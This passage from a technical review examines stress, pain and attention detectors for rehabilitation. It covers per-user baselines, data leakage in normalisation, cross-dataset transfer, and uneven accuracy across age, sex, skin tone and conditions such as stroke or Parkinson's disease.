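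In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish rest, stress and amusement from skin conductance. Their windows overlapped by 99.6%, so consecutive windows shared nearly all their data. The network's averaged F1 was 0.997 when they divided windows from the same recordings at random between training and test, but 0.58 on people it had not been trained on.

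One bad value can also distort a min-max scale, which depends only on the two extremes. If a missed heartbeat raised one resting value to 140 ms, the first patient's range would become 30 to 140 ms, and the drop to 15 ms would score −0.14 instead of −0.75, almost hiding the stress.

### Scaling with data from the future

A longer recording would give a steadier scale, and researchers working with finished datasets can use the whole session, including the stressful part. But doing so makes the test easier than real use.

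Suppose one person's RMSSD is 40 ms at rest and 15 ms under stress, and another's is 80 and 60 ms. Both spend half the session in each state. Scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the whole session, each person scores +1 at rest and −1 under stress, so a classifier only has to check the sign. In a live session, the software would have to classify each reading before the whole session's mean and standard deviation were available. The method also assumes that everyone gets stressed. If a patient stayed calm throughout, roughly half their readings would still fall below zero and be classified as stress.

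This is a form of information leakage, in which a test gives the detector information it would not have in use. It can happen even when nobody in the test was in the training data. *Personalized stress detection from wearable physiological signals via Digital Twin-inspired subject embeddings* (2026) scales each person's signal by its own mean and standard deviation before cutting it into windows, and describes this as a way to avoid leakage. This does keep one person's data from affecting another's scale, but each scaled reading still depends on the same person's later readings.

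Chai and colleagues measured the effect with skin conductance recordings from WESAD, the dataset behind the trainer's stress detector. Their network had an averaged F1 of 0.50 with a scale calculated from other people's data, and 0.68 with one calculated from the tested person's whole recording. They also read the methods of 50 WESAD studies and found that only five stated which data were used to calculate the scale, so readers usually can't tell which kind of scale is behind a published result.

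Leakage can occur even if the baseline contains no stress. In *Baseline normalization choices inflate classification performance in wearable health monitoring*, Tognotti, Otesteanu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 52 people with a fear of spiders, who watched spider videos and then rested for five minutes. When the researchers scaled the data by the full rest period, whose last three minutes were also in the test, their four best classifiers were 89% to 93% accurate on one-minute windows. When they scaled by only the first two minutes and left those out of the test, accuracy was 77% to 85%.

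Part of this gap could come from having five minutes of baseline instead of two. Tognotti and colleagues think this is unlikely because resting measurements tend to settle within about two minutes.

Prajod and André scaled by a baseline alone because a live system would not have the whole recording. Keeping the baseline separate from the test data is harder when calm data is scarce. In *Stressor Type Matters!*, one dataset had only four to six stress-free minutes per person, even after the researchers excluded ten people with too few. Those minutes apparently had to serve as both the baseline and the "no stress" examples in the test.

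### How much a baseline helps

*An Empirical Study Comparing Unobtrusive Physiological Sensors for Stress Detection* (2019) found no consensus on whether to normalise body signals. Some of the studies it cites got better results with unscaled values. Newer results mostly favour some per-user scaling, but the gain varies widely.

In Tognotti and colleagues' tests, results were 11 to 18 percentage points worse without normalisation. That comparison averages over all their baselines, including the one that overlapped with the test, so the gain from a separate resting baseline may be up to three points smaller. The choice of normalisation formula made almost no difference. However, they describe treating each baseline as a single segment, which would give only one value per statistic. It is unclear how they then obtained a minimum and maximum, so the result is weak evidence about min-max scales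 built from a few windows.

The table includes two more studies. Gasparini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized PPG Normalization based on Subject Heartbeat in Resting State Condition*, used a pulse sensor to distinguish mental effort from calm. Byun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automated classification of stress and relaxation responses in major depressive disorder*, recorded ECGs from 147 people, 88 of whom had depression or panic disorder.

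| Study and people | Data used to set each person's scale | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasparini and colleagues, 60 people, mostly students | One minute of rest | 74% | 73% |
| Gasparini and colleagues, 16 young adults | Three one-minute rests | 66% | 68% |
| Gasparini and colleagues, 20 older adults | Three one-minute rests | 63% | 75% |
| Chai and colleagues, WESAD | Whole recording | F1 0.50 | F1 0.68 |
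| Chai and colleagues, 26 people in exercise and stress sessions | Baseline | F1 0.51 | F1 0.47 |
| Chai and colleagues, same 26 people | Whole recording | F1 0.51 | F1 0.49 |
| Byun and colleagues | Up to five visits over 12 weeks | 67% to 73% | 90% to 96% |

Even the short baselines in the table used some data recorded after the readings they corrected. Gasparini and colleagues scaled the height of the pulse wave using the whole recording in every condition. For the young and older adults, they also averaged three rests, the last taken at the end of the session.

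Stretching or compressing each person's pulse signal so that one resting heartbeat always took up 128 samples worked better still, raising accuracy to between 79% and 81% in all three groups. For pulse rate and the average interval, this is almost equivalent to dividing by the resting value. For RMSSD, it in effect divides by the average resting interval, while the simpler method divides by the resting RMSSD, which is less stable from minute to minute. This difference may explain much of the improvement, and it suggests that a short baseline is more useful for heart rate than for HRV.

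Byun and colleagues reported the largest gain, but a therapist could not expect the same gain in a first session. If they set each person's scale using stressed readings as well as calm ones, some of the gain would have the same cause as the rise on WESAD. Chai and colleagues also tried an approach that needs no data from the new user. They first trained their network to recognise movement errors in recordings of 43 other people, which raised its F1 on WESAD from 0.50 to 0.58.

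### When the baseline is wrong

A baseline shows a patient's state while it was recorded, and the patient may not have been calm then. A third invented patient arrives anxious about using the robot. Their RMSSD ranges from 12 to 20 ms during the baseline and stays at 15 ms during the exercise. The scaled value is (15 − 12) / (20 − 12), or about 0.38, well inside the "resting" range. Pain during the baseline has the same effect if it changes the heartbeat.

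Tognotti and colleagues found that a baseline taken during spider videos worked about as well as a resting one in most of their tests, and concluded that normalisation is robust to a person's emotional state during the baseline. This is little reassurance for therapy, because everyone in those tests had an anxious baseline, including the people whose data trained the classifier. The harder case is a classifier trained on calm baselines and used on a patient with an anxious one.

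Waiting for the patient to relax before measuring the baseline may help. Siirtola, Tamminen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emotion with Biosignals*, discarded the first half of WESAD's 20-minute baseline because participants may not have relaxed yet. The same rule would leave the trainer with two and a half minutes. A therapist could also ask how the patient feels before the recording starts. Siirtola and colleagues subtracted people's resting self-reports from their later ones, which improved predictions of how they felt. For pain, though, subtraction would turn a steady 4 out of 10 into zero, so a system would also need to keep the original score.

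A baseline can also become outdated during the session. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues recorded heart, skin, breathing and temperature signals from 31 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove freely, then faced stressors such as a crash and a slow delivery van, then had a recovery period without stressors. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for a classifier separating these phases with three different scales.

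| Data used to set the scale | Stressor phase against free driving | Soon after a stressor against other moments in the stressor phase | Recovery against free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute of free driving | 0.768 | 0.587 | 0.803 |
| Earlier practice drive | 0.610 | 0.554 | 0.583 |
| Whole free-driving and stressor recording | 0.665 | 0.661 | 0.634 |

The first-minute baseline gives the best result in the first column, but with it the classifier rated the recovery period as more stressful than the stressors. Some signals drift with time, so the classifier had partly learned to tell late from early in the session. Skin conductance, for example, changes as the skin under the electrode becomes moister. A detector that uses only heartbeats avoids this source of drift, but a patient's heart rate can also rise steadily over a session as they tire.

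The software could record a new baseline at each pause to correct for drift. But if the patient had been growing more stressed all along, each new baseline would include some of that stress, and the system would report only the change since the last pause.

A baseline recorded in the morning would also be a poor reference for an evening session at home, because heart measures vary with the time of day. In *Heart rate variability with circadian rhythm removed achieved high accuracy*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 50 people wear a smartwatch for three days and take a stressful colour-naming test each morning, afternoon and night. All ten heart measures followed 12-hour and 24-hour rhythms. Removing these rhythms raised accuracy by 13.67% when the training data mixed different times of day. The rhythms differed relatively little from one day to the next, so time of day may matter more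 than the date.

A resting baseline is also the wrong reference for exercise. Movement alone changes the heartbeat, so a calm patient's heart readings may be far outside their resting range during arm exercises. This may be one reason baseline scaling lowered Chai and colleagues' score on the dataset with exercise sessions.

The obvious remedy is a baseline of calm exercise. In the closest test of that idea in these studies, Avramidis and colleagues used the practice drive as a baseline. This almost eliminated the upward drift in predicted stress during free driving, but it was the worst of the three baselines for detecting responses to stressors. Learning to use the simulator may have been stressful, and a patient's first attempt at an exercise could be too.

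*Quantifying Stress and Relaxation* (2025) draws a curve of each person's usual HRV at each heart rate and measures how far their current HRV departs from it. If a patient's heart rate reached 100 beats per minute during exercise, this method would compare their HRV with their usual HRV at that rate, not at rest. It requires recordings across a range of heart rates, and it could still confuse stress with effort if the two affect HRV differently at the same heart rate.

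### Baselines for faces

Some people have low brows or narrow eyes, which software may mistake for signs of pain. A developer can correct for this by recording each patient's neutral expression and subtracting its pain score from later scores. If a patient's face scores 2 at rest and 6 during an exercise, the corrected score is 4. A few seconds of video may be enough, provided the patient is comfortable. If their shoulder already hurts and their "neutral" face scores 5, a score of 6 during the exercise would be corrected to only 1.

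A neutral face provides a starting point but does not show how far the person's face can move. In *Deep-Learning-Derived Facial Electromyogram Signatures of Emotion in Immersive Virtual Reality (bWell)*, Meybodi, Thibault and colleagues (2026) asked twelve healthy adults to smile, frown and raise their eyebrows as strongly as they could for a few seconds each, with a neutral face in between. Sensors inside a virtual-reality headset measured their facial muscle activity. The researchers subtracted each person's neutral activity and then scaled by that person's maximum. This works like min-max scaling, but the range depends less on what happens to occur in a short recording because people produce the maximum on purpose.

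After this calibration, a network trained on the other participants recognised the four posed expressions with an average F1 of 0.88. It correctly identified all the neutral faces and 94% of the smiles, but only 81% of the frowns, the lowest of the four. This weakness matters for pain detection because lowering the brow is one of the main signs of pain.

Calibration did not remove the effects of exertion. When participants jogged on the spot in a virtual scene, activity rose in the cheek muscles and the muscle around the eyes, which also contributes to the pain score. The network's output was related mainly to how physically demanding people found the tasks. A therapy system calibrated this way could still misclassify effort as pain.

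A patient with facial weakness may also have difficulty posing at full strength. If one cheek barely moves, dividing by its small maximum would magnify twitches and electrical noise.

A pain model can also adjust to a new patient's ordinary appearance without labels, but unlabeled data gives no direct evidence of how that patient's face changes in pain. Osama's method, which adapts to each person during testing, still did no better than guessing on two people.

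A few self-reports would provide that evidence. The patient could rate their pain after several movements, and the developer could use the ratings to adjust the threshold or retrain the network's last layer. Even ten ratings, half of them for painful movements, would help show whether the detector works for this patient, because a detector that guessed at random would agree with at least eight of them only about 5% of the time. But the ratings have to include real pain from the exercises, so a patient who has a comfortable first session can't yet provide the ratings needed.

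## Do the detectors work in a setting they were not trained for?

A baseline adjusts a detector to a new person, but not to a kind of stress, pain or camera position missing from its training data. Cross-dataset tests measure how much accuracy a detector loses when these change. For stress, the loss ranges from almost none to so much that the detector is no more accurate than giving the same answer every time.

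### From public speaking to office work

The rehabilitation trainer's stress detector follows a method that Prajod and André tested on two datasets. In WESAD, 15 people spent about ten minutes speaking in public and counting down from 2023 in steps of 17 before a panel. Their "no stress" examples come from 20 minutes in a neutral condition and about six and a half minutes of funny videos. In SWELL-KW, 25 people wrote reports and made presentations under three conditions. They first worked undisturbed. In the two conditions labelled as stress, which came in alternating order, either eight emails interrupted them or they had a third less time.

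Prajod and André trained five classifiers on each dataset. Three used HRV statistics from 60 seconds of heartbeats: a support vector machine, a random forest (many decision trees whose answers are combined) and a small neural network. The other two were larger neural networks that used ten seconds of raw ECG. The last row of the table shows the score a program would get by always giving the more common answer, estimated from the recording lengths.

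| Classifier | Trained and tested on WESAD | Trained on WESAD, tested on SWELL-KW | Trained and tested on SWELL-KW | Trained on SWELL-KW, tested on WESAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, HRV | 87.1% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Random forest, HRV | 86.3% | 48.3% | 67.0% | 63.7% |
| Small network, HRV | 89.5% | 49.0% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| Emotion network, raw ECG | 89.7% | 41.1% | 70.9% | 38.5% |
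| Deep ECGNet, raw ECG | 90.8% | 41.8% | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Always the commoner answer | about 73% | about 63% | about 63% | about 73% |

On the other dataset, every classifier did worse than a program that ignored the heartbeat. However, the support vector machine had kept a little useful information, since its averaged F1 on SWELL-KW was 0.535 and tossing a coin would give about 0.49.

The raw-ECG networks were the most accurate classifiers when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but the least accurate when tested on a different one. Prajod and André suggest that these networks learned features specific to one dataset, possibly including its sensor, whereas HRV statistics depend only on when the R peaks occur. This is plausible, but the networks also received only a sixth as much of each recording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using raw ECG.

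Training on both datasets together did not solve the problem. Accuracy on people from WESAD fell from 87.1% to 79.6% for the support vector machine and from 90.8% to 71.1% for Deep ECGNet. Results on people from SWELL-KW stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The support vector machine's small advantage also disappeared when Prajod, Mahesh and André repeated the test in 2024 with a simpler version of this classifier and more closely spaced windows. Its accuracy on SWELL-KW was 43.9%, compared with 45.0% for the random forest.

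### Does the type of stressor decide?

The 2024 study added two datasets to find out why the transfer had failed. ForDigitStress covers 40 people in a mock job interview and includes saliva measurements of cortisol, a stress hormone. VerBIO covers people giving short talks to an audience, and the study used data from 45 of the speakers. Like the speech in WESAD, these tasks cause stress because other people are judging the participant. The table gives the random forest's accuracy using HRV statistics from a pulse sensor.

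| Trained on | Tested on WESAD | Tested on ForDigitStress | Tested on VerBIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 82.6% | 74.0% | 90.7% |
| ForDigitStress | 82.0% | 82.9% | 86.5% |
| VerBIO | 75.9% | 82.3% | 96.2% |

These classifiers transferred far better than those trained on WESAD and tested on SWELL-KW, or the reverse. A random forest trained on job interviews was nearly as accurate on WESAD as one trained on WESAD. Merging the three datasets also did little harm to accuracy, and it raised the small network's accuracy on WESAD from 82.9% to 86.3%. Prajod, Mahesh and André conclude that whether a detector transfers depends largely on the type of stressor, and little on the brand of sensor or the intensity of stress.

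Their data fit this conclusion but cannot establish it, because SWELL-KW differs from the other datasets in several ways at once. It is the only one without a social stressor, and its participants did not report feeling stressed, rating their stress at 3.5 out of 10 on average. Even classifiers trained on SWELL-KW were only slightly more accurate on new people from the same dataset than always giving the same answer, so they had learned little that could be useful elsewhere.

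Doubtful labels are probably not the whole explanation. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested a newer model on 21 people from SWELL-KW, and relabelling the email interruptions as low stress did not change the result much. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.70 for new people, but ranged across individuals from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.98.

The sensor could also explain the results, because all the successful transfers used pulse sensors and all the failures used ECG. VerBIO includes ECG recordings, but the researchers left them out to avoid redundant comparisons. Moving an ECG classifier from WESAD to VerBIO would have been a useful test, because it would have kept the social stressor while changing the signal from pulse to ECG. Earlier work by Mishra and colleagues, which the 2024 study summarises, also suggests that the sensor may matter.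 Their ECG classifiers detected stress from mental arithmetic well in a second ECG dataset, but lost 15% to 30% in performance on pulse datasets that also used mental arithmetic.

The same work provides evidence that the stressor matters too. Even within a dataset, performance fell by roughly 20% to 40% when the test included being startled or enduring painful cold.

Speech may also explain why detectors transfer between the three social datasets. In WESAD and the other two, people had to talk mainly during the stressful part, so a detector that had partly learned to recognise talking could do well on all three. It would fail on SWELL-KW, where people wrote reports, which involves little talking.

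### The same people under different stressors

A newer experiment removes several of these doubts by keeping the people and the ECG equipment the same. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, Antonides and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 127 healthy adults who did four stressful tasks. The researchers left each task out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could tell that task from rest and everyday activity. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for one of their classifiers, tested on 26 people whose data it had not been trained on. For tasks that people did twice, it shows the first attempt.

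| Stressful task | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to sing in front of others | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Solving visual puzzles | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adding numbers as they are read out | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Reacting quickly to avoid a tone | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Some stressors were much harder to detect than others, but leaving a stressor out of training usually didn't make a large difference. Waiting to sing was hard to detect whether or not the training data included it. A classifier trained only on that task reached 0.76, so people's hearts did respond to it, but apparently differently than to the other tasks. A detector trained on a mixture of stressors can therefore miss one of them.

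These results partly support the 2024 conclusion, since the result for the social stressor differed from the others. They also show that a detector can recognise some unfamiliar stressors fairly well. The tone task produced the best result even though it was not used in training, perhaps because it caused a strong and distinctive response. Uendes and colleagues say it evokes frustration and fear of punishment. Frustration is also common in rehabilitation, so the result is mildly encouraging for using detectors in therapy.

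The classifier wrongly reported stress in 58% of the test windows recorded while people were walking, washing dishes or vacuuming, compared with 21% when they were standing. This happened even though the training data included these activities, all labelled "no stress". The classifier's sensitivity to mental stress was 80%. A simpler classifier made nearly as many false alarms during movement, so the more complex method did not solve the problem. Doubling the window to 60 seconds raised the overall area under the curve only from 0.741 to 0.759.

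These results show that training a detector on calm people who are exercising, as suggested earlier, may not be enough if the detector uses only an ECG. Uendes and colleagues suggest adding a motion sensor or skin conductance. A rehabilitation robot already measures how the patient moves, which could help software estimate physical effort, but the same movement may take much more effort from a weak patient than from a healthy volunteer.

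### What a therapy dataset would need

Stress in therapy often comes from movements that are difficult, tiring or painful. None of the four datasets in the 2024 study contains this kind of stress, and Prajod, Mahesh and André say future work should test physical stress. Following their advice to match the stressor would therefore require data from therapy itself.

Most of the available data comes from other settings and younger people. *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables* reviews 13 public datasets, nine of them recorded in laboratories and all but one limited to healthy people. The participants' average age is about 25. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* found 32 open datasets usable for studying stress, but stress was a key aim of only 11.

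Prajod and André point out that deliberately stressing patients would be hard to justify. Developers could instead record heart signals during ordinary sessions and ask patients after each exercise how stressed they felt. Some patients would have few stressful moments, and those who were struggling most might find the questions a burden. A modest dataset would still show whether an existing detector's output matches patients' own ratings during the exercises it is meant to monitor.

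### Do newer and larger models transfer better?

Recent results do not show that stress detectors work reliably in settings they were not trained for. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026) tested detectors that use skin conductance on five datasets, scoring them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect answers. On the WESAD dataset, a random forest fell from 0.739 to 0.197 when trained on data from outside WESAD, and a neural network fell from 0.757 to 0.148. The drops were smaller on the ROAD dataset, from 0.424 to 0.326 for the random forest and from 0.390 to 0.337 for the neural network.

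WESAD was the easiest dataset for detectors trained on it and the hardest for detectors trained on other datasets. This matters because WESAD is popular, and a high score on it may be weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Pooling the training data helped the neural network but not the forest. The forest approach did better when the researchers trained a separate forest on each source dataset and combined the predictions.

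Another approach is to pretrain a large model on a great deal of unlabelled data and then adjust it with labelled examples. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) describes a model trained on 822,247 four-minute pulse recordings from 120 people who wore a smartwatch for up to 100 days. After adjustment on WESAD, it separated stress from calm with an area under the ROC curve of 0.985. The area was only 0.591 when the model was adjusted on labelled data from the smartwatch study, and its accuracy was 62.5%, slightly below the 62.9% it would have reached by always giving the more common answer.

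The researchers adjusted the model to each dataset separately, so this comparison does not test whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. It does suggest that stress in daily life is hard to detect even with labelled examples from the same setting. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, because people report stress some time after their bodies react, and a period labelled as stressful can contain calm stretches. The laboratory score is also less certain than it looks, because the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 73 recordings.

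On most tasks, including detecting stress in daily life, pretraining a model on everyday data gave better results than pretraining the same model on clean hospital recordings. *FEEL* (2026) found a similar pattern for emotion, with models trained on laboratory data transferring less consistently than those trained on data from real life or moderately controlled settings. Its best F1 score for moving from a moderately controlled setting to real life was 0.88. That score is the highest of many combinations and is for telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, so a developer should not expect it from a stress detector.

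### From heat to electric shocks and sore shoulders

Pain detectors also transfer unevenly, depending on which dataset they were trained on. The detector that Prajod, Huber and André trained on shoulder patients wrongly detected pain in nearly three quarters of the pain-free faces in BioVid, the heat-pain dataset. Their detector trained on BioVid transferred better. Between BioVid and the shoulder patients, its sensitivity rose from 54% to 61% and its specificity fell from 87% to 80%, so the average of the two stayed at about 70%.

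One detector trained on healthy volunteers maintained its performance when tested on four patients, but it still missed 39% of the images labelled as pain. Its overall accuracy was 67%, slightly lower than always answering "pain" would have achieved on the same test set.

To find out why the two detectors behaved differently, the researchers mapped the parts of each face that most influenced each detector's output. The shoulder detector appeared to rely more on closed eyes and the heat detector more on visible teeth. They then tested whether a simple classifier could recognise these features from each detector's internal values. The averaged F1 for visible teeth was 83% with the heat detector and 73% with the shoulder detector. For closed eyes, it was 78% with the heat detector and 82% with the shoulder detector.

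Prajod, Huber and André suggest that closed eyes caused many of the false alarms, because some BioVid volunteers shut their eyes when they were not in pain. But closed eyes appeared in only about a fifth of the pain-free test images, so even if the shoulder detector misclassified all of these, most of its false alarms would have come from people with open eyes. Lighting, camera angle or the volunteers' resting expressions might account for the rest.

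Transfer between kinds of laboratory pain seems easier. *Cross-Database Evaluation of Pain Recognition from Facial Video* reports robust results between BioVid and X-ITE, and better results after combining the two databases. This may not have been a transfer from heat to electric pain, though. *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* confirms that X-ITE contains both kinds, and two later papers by Prajod's group disagree about which one the test used.

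A more explicit attempt to move from heat to electric pain had weak results. In *Faces of Experimental Pain*, Prajod, Schiller and colleagues (2024) kept the BioVid network fixed and trained new classifiers on its output to recognise no, low and high pain in the AI4Pain dataset. Their two classifiers were 59% and 60% accurate on the people used to tune them, but 49% and 43% on the final test, where the best official baseline scored 43%. If the test had AI4Pain's usual mix of recordings, always answering "low pain" would score 48%. The heat network's features may be useful for electric pain, but this test gives little evidence of it.

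Moving to hospitals and care homes would be a bigger change. Patients there may be lying down, wearing an oxygen mask or showing distress unrelated to pain, and the tests above include none of these conditions. Kyprakis and colleagues, who use body signals to detect pain caused by electric stimulation, say they do not yet know whether their method would work for chronic pain, nerve pain or pain after surgery.

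Even systems intended for patients may be tested on volunteers. *Decentralized Tele-Rehabilitation via Edge AI-Oracle Architecture for Spatiotemporal Pain Assessment* describes a pain detector for remote rehabilitation that its developers tested first on artificial faces and then on BioVid. BioVid is a better test because its faces are real, but its volunteers are a poor substitute for patients exercising at home.

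### A new desk and a new camera

For attention, better gaze models lose less accuracy on new cameras. In Li and Soleymani's tests, their larger model was almost as accurate on laptop images from a dataset it was not trained on as the standard model was on its own dataset. This is the clearest improvement among the three kinds of detector, although gaze models measure where people look, not whether they are paying attention.

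A gaze model also needs a usable view of the face, which is harder to get outside a laboratory. In *Overcoming Challenges in Video-Based Health Monitoring*, Ferreira, Marinheiro and colleagues (2025) asked 46 office workers to run webcam software on their own computers for three months. The software measured heart rate, blinking and emotional expression. The workers had received training and instructions to sit in good light, but the researchers obtained 42% less usable data than they expected from four hours of computer use a day.

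Some of this loss occurred because workers had to start the software themselves and because it could not use the webcam during video calls. Face detection also became less reliable when workers turned more than about 45 degrees from the camera, for example to talk to a colleague or look at a second monitor.

An attention detector could easily count these gaps as inattention. The software for online advertisements described earlier counts a viewer as inattentive after a second without a detected face. That rule could flag someone who was concentrating on a second monitor. It could also flag a patient at home who turned towards a relative helping with the exercise, or who moved the laptop aside to make room for the robot. Before the first session, a therapist could ask the patient to look at each place the exercise requires and check that the software still finds the face. This would take a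 minute or two and would need repeating whenever someone moved the camera.

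## For which patients are the detectors less reliable?

The rehabilitation trainer's stress detector averaged 87% accuracy on 15 people, but Arora and colleagues give no results for individuals. The detector could have been right 93% of the time for 13 of them and 48% of the time, no better than chance, for the other two. If the people it works poorly for have something in common, such as age or an illness, a therapist would need to know before relying on it.

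### How much results differ between people

Some researchers publish a score for each person. In *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations*, Ahmad and Zafar (2026) trained a network to classify stress as low, medium or high from the ECG. *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026) describes a video system that adapts to each new person, and gives scores for ten people from BioVid and ten from StressID, a collection of videos of people doing stressful tasks.

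| Detector | Measure | People | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress level from the ECG | Accuracy | 9 | 48% | 74% | 79% |
| Pain from facial video | Averaged F1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Stress from facial video | Averaged F1 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

In the ECG test, accuracy was between 73% and 79% for eight of the nine people and 48% for the ninth. A second network reached 44% for that person, but when Ahmad and Zafar combined what the two networks had learned, accuracy rose to 73%. The person's heartbeat did contain usable information, so a low score does not prove that a detector can't work for someone.

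The new method's lowest pain score for any one person, an averaged F1 of 0.33, is less encouraging. A detector that gave the same answer for every clip would also score 0.33 if half the clips showed pain. Eight competing methods scored between 0.40 and 0.44 on the same person. The new method averaged 0.79 over all ten people, compared with 0.68 for the weakest of those eight, but it scored lower than that method on this person (0.33 versus 0.40).

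A detector can miss all of a person's stress and still have fairly high accuracy for that person. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) tested a stress detector on wristband recordings from the 15 people in the WESAD dataset. Its average accuracy was 93.0%, but it missed all 21 stressful windows for one person. Because each person had 72 to 76 calm windows, a detector that never reported stress would still be about 78% accurate for that person.

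Hihn and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on a pain detector that uses the ECG and skin conductance. Across BioVid's 87 people, its accuracy averaged 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. Because each person contributed only 40 clips, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points even if the detector were equally good for everyone. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about 12 points, which reflects real differences between people. Seven earlier methods on the same task have standard deviations between 11 and 16 points, so the spread isn't specific to this design.

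### What a small test can show about a group

If a detector fails for one person in ten, a test on five people has a 59% chance of including none of the people it fails for. With 15 people, the chance is 21%. Developers would need to test 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Comparing a detector's accuracy between groups of patients takes many participants. If accuracy varies between people as much as it did for Hihn and colleagues, a study with three of its 15 participants over 70 would have to find a gap of about 19 points between older and younger participants before chance became an unlikely explanation. With the same variation, developers would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. BioVid has 87 people in total, and the shoulder pain database has 25. Filming each person for longer would not help much, because more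 frames of the same person don't show how accuracy varies between people.

### Age, skin tone and sex

The usual pain datasets contain few older people. BioVid's volunteers were no older than 65, but the average age in long-term care is above 83, according to Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) in *SynPAIN*. To get large, balanced groups, they used an image generator to produce 10,710 pictures of artificial people. Each person has a neutral picture and an expressive one, which shows either pain or something else, such as laughter. The set covers men and women, two age ranges (20 to 35 and 75 to 93) and five ethnic groups.

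Taati and colleagues then ran an existing pain detector on these faces. It had learned from the shoulder patients and from real older adults.

| Artificial faces | Area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Young | 0.729 |
| Old | 0.663 |
| Women | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.670 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.721 |
| East Asian | 0.708 |
| Black | 0.697 |
| White | 0.690 |
| South Asian | 0.667 |

The age gap is plausible, since wrinkles can resemble a lowered brow or hide a small movement. It was widest among East Asian faces, at 0.779 for the young and 0.623 for the old. But the faces were generated, so nobody in the pictures was in pain. The generator drew what it had learned to associate with the word "pain", and it may draw pain more clearly on a young woman than on an old man. The prompts also covered 43 nationalities for white faces but only nine for East Asian ones. These gaps are a good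 reason to test the detector on real people from each group, though they are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be.

A clearer difference by skin tone appeared one step earlier, when software had to find the face. Taati and colleagues ran FaceReader, a commercial program that measures action units, on every picture. It failed to find 11.4% of Black faces and 1.0% of white ones. Among pictures showing pain, it missed 29.9% of Black faces and 3.6% of white ones. It also missed old faces more often than young ones (6.8% against 1.2%) and men more often than women (6.6% against 2.0%).

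When the software cannot find a patient's face, it gives no pain score, so the patient's pain goes unreported. If the attention detector treats a missing face as inattention, as the advertising software described earlier does, the coach might tell a grimacing patient to look at the screen. The rates may differ with real cameras and faces, but a clinic could check them fairly easily by counting the frames in which the software fails to find each patient's face.

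Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, trained four models on real faces from the shoulder pain database, which has 13 women and 12 men. They write that no earlier work had examined the fairness of pain detectors. All four models detected a larger share of women's pain frames than of men's. A standard image network detected 94% of women's and 86% of men's, while the best model, a vision transformer, detected 97% and 95%. The image network also made more false alarms on women, at 3.4% of pain-free frames against 1.7% for men, so it was more likely to label a woman's face as showing pain whether or not she was in pain.

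One likely reason is that women supplied about twice as many pain frames as men. Green and colleagues then added artificial pain frames to balance pain against no pain, which left still more women than men in the training images.

Their test is weak evidence about new patients, however, because both the training and test data included frames from every person. Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, measured how much such overlap can affect stress detection. On WESAD, their detectors were 55% to 83% accurate on new people and over 99.7% accurate when the training data included earlier recordings of the same people. Each person had only one session, so some of that gain may come from features of the session rather than the person.

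Both 2025 tests found that detectors miss more pain in men, but an earlier test of the detector that Taati and colleagues used found little difference on real faces. The detector's scores correlated with the coded pain at 0.50 for women and 0.46 for men. Detectors may be slightly less reliable for men, but these results don't establish by how much.

### Illness, disability and faces that show little

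Taati and colleagues tested a pain detector on 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes. The area under the curve was 0.787 for those with dementia and 0.763 for the others, so dementia did not make pain expressions harder to detect. The labels came from facial coding, so this result cannot show whether the faces matched what people felt. The detector was also trained on other people from the same recordings, and a new care home would be a harder test.

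Facial weakness may make the detectors less reliable, but Taati and colleagues leave it to future work, along with Parkinson's disease. A stroke usually weakens the lower half of one side of the face and largely spares the forehead, because both halves of the brain control the upper face. A patient may therefore still be able to lower the brow, a main sign of pain, but not raise the upper lip on the weak side. If the healthy side of the lip rises to an intensity of 4 and the weak side does not move, software that averages the two sides would record 2. Bell's palsy damages the facial nerve itself, so it can also weaken the brow and eyelid on that side, and more of the pain score could be wrong. A drooping mouth might also cause a network trained only on symmetrical faces to overestimate or underestimate pain.

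Parkinson's disease often reduces movement on both sides of the face. A patient with the disease could be in considerable pain with an almost still face, and a detector that uses only the face would probably miss the pain. Subtracting a neutral expression would not help, because the face changes too little.

Some healthy people also show little facial reaction to pain. Hihn and colleagues describe an earlier video detector that first picked out the training participants who most resembled the new person. This raised accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.8% for pain in one forearm and from 67.6% to 67.8% for the other. The gains were small partly because some participants' faces barely reacted to the heat, a problem that choosing better training examples cannot fix.

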